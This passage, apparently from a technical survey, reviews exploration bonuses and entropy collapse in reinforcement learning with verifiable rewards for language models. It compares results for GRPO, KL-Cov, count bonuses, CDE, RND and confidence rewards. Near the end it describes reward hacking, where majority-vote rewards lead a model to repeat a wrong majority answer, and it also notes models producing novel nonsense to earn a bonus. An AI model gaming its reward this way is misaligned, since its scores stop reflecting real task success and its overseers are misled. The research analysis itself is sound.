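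EIPO aimed to match the best task-only policy, which would make its own policy optimal for the task. HEPO instead uses a policy trained on hints as its reference, so a policy that matches it may still be far from optimal. If an exploration bonus replaced the hints, the reference would be a policy trained only to seek novelty, which may earn very little task reward. Lee and colleagues report that HEPO also works with exploration bonuses on hard exploration tasks, but they have no proof that it converges to the best policy.

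## Exploration bonuses in training language models to reason

Researchers also use exploration bonuses to train language models to solve mathematics and programming problems. Some of these models improve early and then get worse, but the clearest examples come from rewards for confidence, which discourage exploration. Bonuses for novelty have had mixed results. In some experiments they slowed learning at first but raised the model's final score, the reverse of the usual trade-off.

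### Learning from checkable answers

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), training repeats three steps:

1. The model generates several solutions to a problem, drawing each token at random according to its probabilities.
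2. A program checks each final answer and gives a task reward, usually 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm makes the solutions that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this, the size of the change depends on each solution's advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for solution i, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards for all the solutions to that problem. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The reward is also sparse, because, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, only the final answer earns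 it and the reasoning steps before it get no direct feedback.

Researchers measure the result with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k solutions to a problem is right. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy. If c of n sampled solutions are right, the usual estimate for one problem is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two correct solutions out of eight, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is 0.79. Pass@1 and pass@k can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 0.3 but a pass@8 of 0.94.

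### Why the answers grow less varied

RLVR usually raises pass@1 but makes a model's solutions more alike. One reason is that GRPO gives every right solution to a problem the same advantage. Suppose five of eight solutions reach the right answer by algebra, one reaches it by geometry and two are wrong. Algebra then gets five times as much total reinforcement as geometry and becomes even more common in the next batch. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup describe this effect in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) and correct for it by giving more credit to less probable solutions. They report higher accuracy and more problems solved at least once over repeated samples.

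Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derive the general rule. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each action in each state, one update with step size η changes the entropy in state s by about

$$-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s),\; \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when already probable actions do well and rises when a rare action does well. A pretrained model's most probable tokens are often good ones, so the covariance stayed positive throughout training and entropy kept falling.

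In runs of 2,400 updates on 11 models, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 updates. Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R and entropy H closely followed the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

with a and b depending on the model and the training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, for example, accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.48 as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and can't go above 0.50. Using only the first 36 steps, they predicted the final accuracy of one family of models to within about 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. They caution that other researchers have seen different patterns with other models and training data.

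The loss of variety also spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a model's answers became less varied even on problems it had never solved, which give no correctness signal. After enough training, the model had solved fewer of the training problems than the original model did with the same number of samples.

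A low-entropy model can also be confident in wrong answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that confidence was least reliable in the models that lost the most entropy.

A model trained without a bonus is therefore a weaker baseline here than in the small mazes. It trains on the right reward, but it may stop improving because it has stopped producing alternatives. A bonus that preserves variety could raise final performance as well as learning speed.

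### Entropy bonuses

The simplest remedy is to reward entropy directly, but Cui and colleagues found this bonus hard to tune. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but the model did no better than without the bonus. A penalty for moving away from the original model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

They had more success changing the update instead of the reward. A few tokens contribute most of the covariance. At the first step, the top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their method KL-Cov penalises large changes to the probabilities of the highest-covariance tokens, and Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update. They compared both methods with plain GRPO and with "clip-higher", which relaxes the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. GRPO normally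 limits changes in both directions, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the upper limit lowers entropy. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests after training on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 problems.

| Model | GRPO | Clip-higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 38.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
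| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

Clip-higher raised both entropy and accuracy early in training, but training then became unstable, and accuracy levelled off and declined. This partly matches the pattern that critics of bonuses expect, although clip-higher still finished slightly ahead of plain GRPO on average.

With KL-Cov, entropy was still more than ten times higher than with GRPO when GRPO's had levelled off, and accuracy was higher too. A model can therefore improve without using up its entropy. The entropy bonus also preserved entropy but brought no gain, so accuracy must depend on more than the amount of randomness. A uniform bonus encourages alternatives at every token, including those where only one continuation makes sense. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that entropy is naturally higher at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and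 when the model checks its own work. Its method gives these tokens a larger advantage, up to a limit, without directly training the model to be more random.

### Counting answers

Novelty bonuses require a way to tell whether a solution is new. Two solutions almost never match word for word, so counting whole texts is useless. Song and colleagues count final answers instead, since even with many samples the original model gave fewer than 50 different answers per problem on average. Their basic bonus is the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem. They prove in a bandit model that counting answers helps only if learning from one solution carries over to others with the same answer. Otherwise the regret can grow with the number of possible solutions, which is far larger than the number of answers.

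This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably raise test scores. Song and colleagues suggest that it encourages wasted repetition. Trying a poor option again makes sense when payoffs are random, but a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is always wrong. The model still receives a bonus of 0.71 the second time it gives that answer.

They tried two changes. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus becomes a penalty after an answer's fourth appearance. The second ignores history and penalises answers repeated within the current group of eight. The next table compares scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, each averaged over three runs. The longest curves cover about 700 updates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 3,840 problems from DAPO-Math, which is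 harder.

| Model | Bonus | Pass@1, best | Pass@1, final | Pass@32, best | Pass@32, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | none | 0.231 | 0.215 | 0.465 | 0.395 |
| Llama | count | 0.236 | 0.233 | 0.472 | 0.425 |
| Llama | count minus constant | 0.242 | 0.228 | 0.473 | 0.417 |
| Llama | group repetition | 0.241 | 0.238 | 0.467 | 0.426 |
| Qwen | none | 0.403 | 0.399 | 0.627 | 0.580 |
| Qwen | count | 0.397 | 0.392 | 0.627 | 0.580 |
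| Qwen | count minus constant | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Qwen | group repetition | 0.413 | 0.412 | 0.631 | 0.594 |

Llama's largest late declines came in training without any bonus. Some of each decline comes from picking the best checkpoint as the point of comparison, but pass@32 fell from 0.465 to 0.395, and the standard deviations between runs were only 0.02 to 0.03. Loss of variety is a more natural explanation than a distorted objective, since these models were trained on correctness with only a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

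For Qwen, the count bonus with a constant subtracted gave a lower pass@1 than no bonus after 100 updates but a higher one at the end. The plain count bonus ended slightly lower, at 0.392 against 0.399, although that difference is within the variation between runs. When Llama trained on the harder problems, the bonus with a constant subtracted gave a pass@32 of 0.448 at the best checkpoint, compared with 0.474 without a bonus, but its final score was higher.

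### Rewarding improbable solutions

Dai, Song and colleagues first tried a count bonus based on a numerical summary of each whole solution. It failed because most solutions fell into the same few groups, much as hashed images did in the MiniGrid experiments. Their method, which Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *CDE*, short for curiosity-driven exploration, therefore uses the model's own probabilities:

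$$B = -\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_{<t}, q),$$

where q is the problem and $o_1,\dots,o_T$ are the tokens of the solution. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the bonus would be 0.11, and if every token had a probability of 0.5, it would be 0.69. An entropy bonus at a given token is the same whichever token the model picks, while this bonus is larger for an improbable choice. Among right solutions, it therefore favours unfamiliar ones. Among wrong solutions, it leaves confident mistakes with the largest net penalty. A cap keeps the bonus below a fixed fraction of the correctness reward, so a wrong solution can't earn a positive reward by being strange.

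The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DAPO-Math. On the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong school students, accuracy rose more slowly with the bonus than without it, then caught up and finished higher. The final average over four tests depended on what happened to the bonus weight:

| Bonus weight during training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2 |
| Constant | 48.2 |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7 |
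| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7 |
| High at first, then removed abruptly | 50.6 |

The constant and abrupt schedules are identical until the bonus disappears, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of leaving it on. The 2.4-point gap is the best evidence from language models that a lasting bonus lowers final performance by changing what the model trains to maximise. With the constant bonus, entropy kept fluctuating. Pass@16 was also lower than without a bonus on all three tests with pass@16 results, so the extra randomness didn't help the model solve more problems with repeated attempts. However, these differences are small for such short tests. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, the pass@16 gap (36.2% against 39.2%) is about one problem.

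The bonus also kept the model's correct solutions more probable than its wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, this difference was present at first but disappeared during training. Preserving it would make the model's probabilities more useful for choosing among several solutions.

### RND in a language model

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, applied RND to a language model's internal activations, so that solutions with unfamiliar activations earn a larger bonus. They added it to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO. When every solution could earn the bonus, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by generating novel nonsense. They therefore restricted the bonus to right answers:

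$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda\, r_{\text{novelty}} & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -1 & \text{if it is wrong,}\end{cases}$$

leaving out a small penalty for very long solutions. A right answer now always beats a wrong one, but the bonus can still favour a less accurate method. Suppose a familiar method is right 90% of the time and earns no bonus, while an unfamiliar one is right 80% of the time and earns a bonus of 0.5 when it is. Their expected rewards are 0.8 and 1.0, so the model learns to prefer the second.

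The experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B for 300 updates on DAPO-Math, with four problems and 16 solutions to each per update. They also tested a decoupled method, ExpDis, which works as follows:

1. An explorer trains for 200 updates with the bonus.
2. A filter keeps the explorer's shortest right solution to each problem, up to 500 solutions, and discards any that run too long or repeat themselves in loops.
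3. A separate student, starting from the original model, learns to imitate these solutions and then trains for 100 updates on correctness alone.

The full version divides the same 300 updates among several explorers and rounds. Scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.42 | 73.82 |
| DAPO | 45.63 | 74.64 |
| DAPO with RND bonus | 45.08 | 74.43 |
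| DAPO, four times as many updates | 47.28 | 76.24 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.93 | 77.83 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.81 | 83.04 |

The RND bonus made the wording and the answers more varied but slightly lowered accuracy. Punjwani and Goldblum saw a similar average loss across bonus weights from 0.25 to 2, with three runs. The loss in mathematics was small, but scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions also fell below the original model's. The correctness reward covers only mathematics, so it can't correct damage elsewhere.

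ExpDis avoided that damage and did much better in mathematics. Removing the bonus may not explain the student's whole lead, since imitating short, clean solutions is useful training in itself. Keeping only the shortest valid solution worked better than keeping every correct one. However, a student that only imitated solutions, without the final training on correctness, scored slightly below plain DAPO on the 2024 AIME.

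*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also rewards novelty in correct solutions, but its single model gained about 5 points in pass@1 and 7 in pass@16 over GRPO. It too used Qwen3-1.7B, so the loss with RND does not apply to all novelty bonuses on that model. *ExTra* measures novelty differently and adds the bonus after GRPO has normalised the rewards. It also restarts from promising points in partial solutions, which may account for some of the gain.

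### Rewards for confidence

Another group of methods uses no checker and rewards the model for confident or self-consistent answers. Researchers call these rewards intrinsic because they come from the model's own output, but they are nearly the opposite of exploration bonuses. One of them is the entropy bonus with its sign reversed. They also replace the task reward rather than adding to it, so there is no bonus weight to reduce.

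Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested three such rewards:

- **Self-certainty** measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from uniform.
- **Token-level entropy** rewards low entropy at each token.
- **Trajectory-level entropy** rewards solutions whose tokens have high probabilities.

They proved that, for simplified policies, all three reduce entropy. They trained several models on MATH, using 128 problems per update and eight solutions per problem. The table gives the share of problems solved on MATH500, a test of about 500 problems.

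| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-certainty | 0.524 | 0.583 | 0.526 | 0.496 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | self-certainty | 0.587 | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.532 |
| Qwen3-4B | self-certainty | 0.591 | 0.571 | 0.522 | 0.518 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3-4B | token-level entropy | 0.591 | 0.722 | 0.723 | 0.798 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | self-certainty | 0.532 | 0.630 | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.670 |
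| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | self-certainty | 0.636 | 0.621 | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.496 |

In the first two rows, the score rises early but ends below its starting point. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, which had already trained heavily on mathematics, was still improving after 80 updates. Qwen3-4B got worse with self-certainty and much better with token-level entropy, although its AIME 2025 score fell from 0.50 to 0.31 with the latter. The Instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions and started with low entropy, declined from the beginning.

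Much of the early gain came from formatting answers correctly and finishing within the length limit, rather than from better reasoning. At the start, Qwen2.5-3B put 67 of its answers in the wrong format, and after 20 updates only 3. Over the same period, the number of right answers in any format went from 291 to 289, and after 40 updates it fell to 261. (The published text gives 235, but the breakdown by format adds up to 261.) Early in training, some models also kept rechecking a right answer until they hit the length limit. Greater confidence made them stop in time, but later they stopped too soon. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often introduce a correction, became less than half as common in Qwen2.5-3B's solutions.

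A reward for agreement fails in a similar way. Under majority voting, if five of eight solutions give the answer 12, those five earn the reward whether or not 12 is right. Training then makes the model give the majority answer more consistently, even when it is wrong, so the reward helps only while the majority is usually right. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared this reward with training on true answers. The two did about equally well at first. Then the voting reward kept rising while the accuracy of the rewarded answers fell, along with scores on separate test problems. This happened at every setting tested.

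This is reward hacking, because the model can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer. The problem gets worse when the model stops producing other answers, since a majority vote can then no longer correct its mistake. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewards that never use the true answer generally can't do better than rewards for correctness, except under strong assumptions about what the model can already produce.

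### What differs from games and grid worlds

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent starts with no useful behaviour and may never find most of the rewards without a bonus. Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, could solve 43% of the test problems in one attempt and 74% in 64 attempts before this training began. The model therefore has less left to discover with a bonus, and the bonus can damage abilities it already had.

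Song and colleagues came closer to the conditions of a hard game by collecting 996 problems that Llama had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The model solved more of these problems during training with their bonuses than with GRPO, and the gap was larger than on easier problems. But training on this set did not meaningfully improve test results, with or without a bonus.

The training runs are also short. Punjwani and Goldblum's 300 updates used 19,200 solutions, and DAPO was still improving when they continued it for four times as long. Their comparison therefore measures final performance after little training and provides little evidence about asymptotic performance. With longer training, the bonus might have helped or done more damage. Most of these experiments also use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The gains from KL-Cov were about three times larger at 32 billion than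 at 7 billion, so the results may not carry over to much larger models.

Researchers usually judge a game-playing policy by its average return, but a language model can attempt the same problem many times. Variety in its answers then counts towards final performance, if a checker or a vote can pick out a right one. At the end of Qwen's training on DAPO-Math, subtracting a constant from the count bonus gave the higher pass@1 (0.419 against 0.412), while penalising repetition within the group gave the higher pass@32 (0.594 against 0.589). The gaps are small, but they show that the best bonus can depend on how many attempts the model will have in use.
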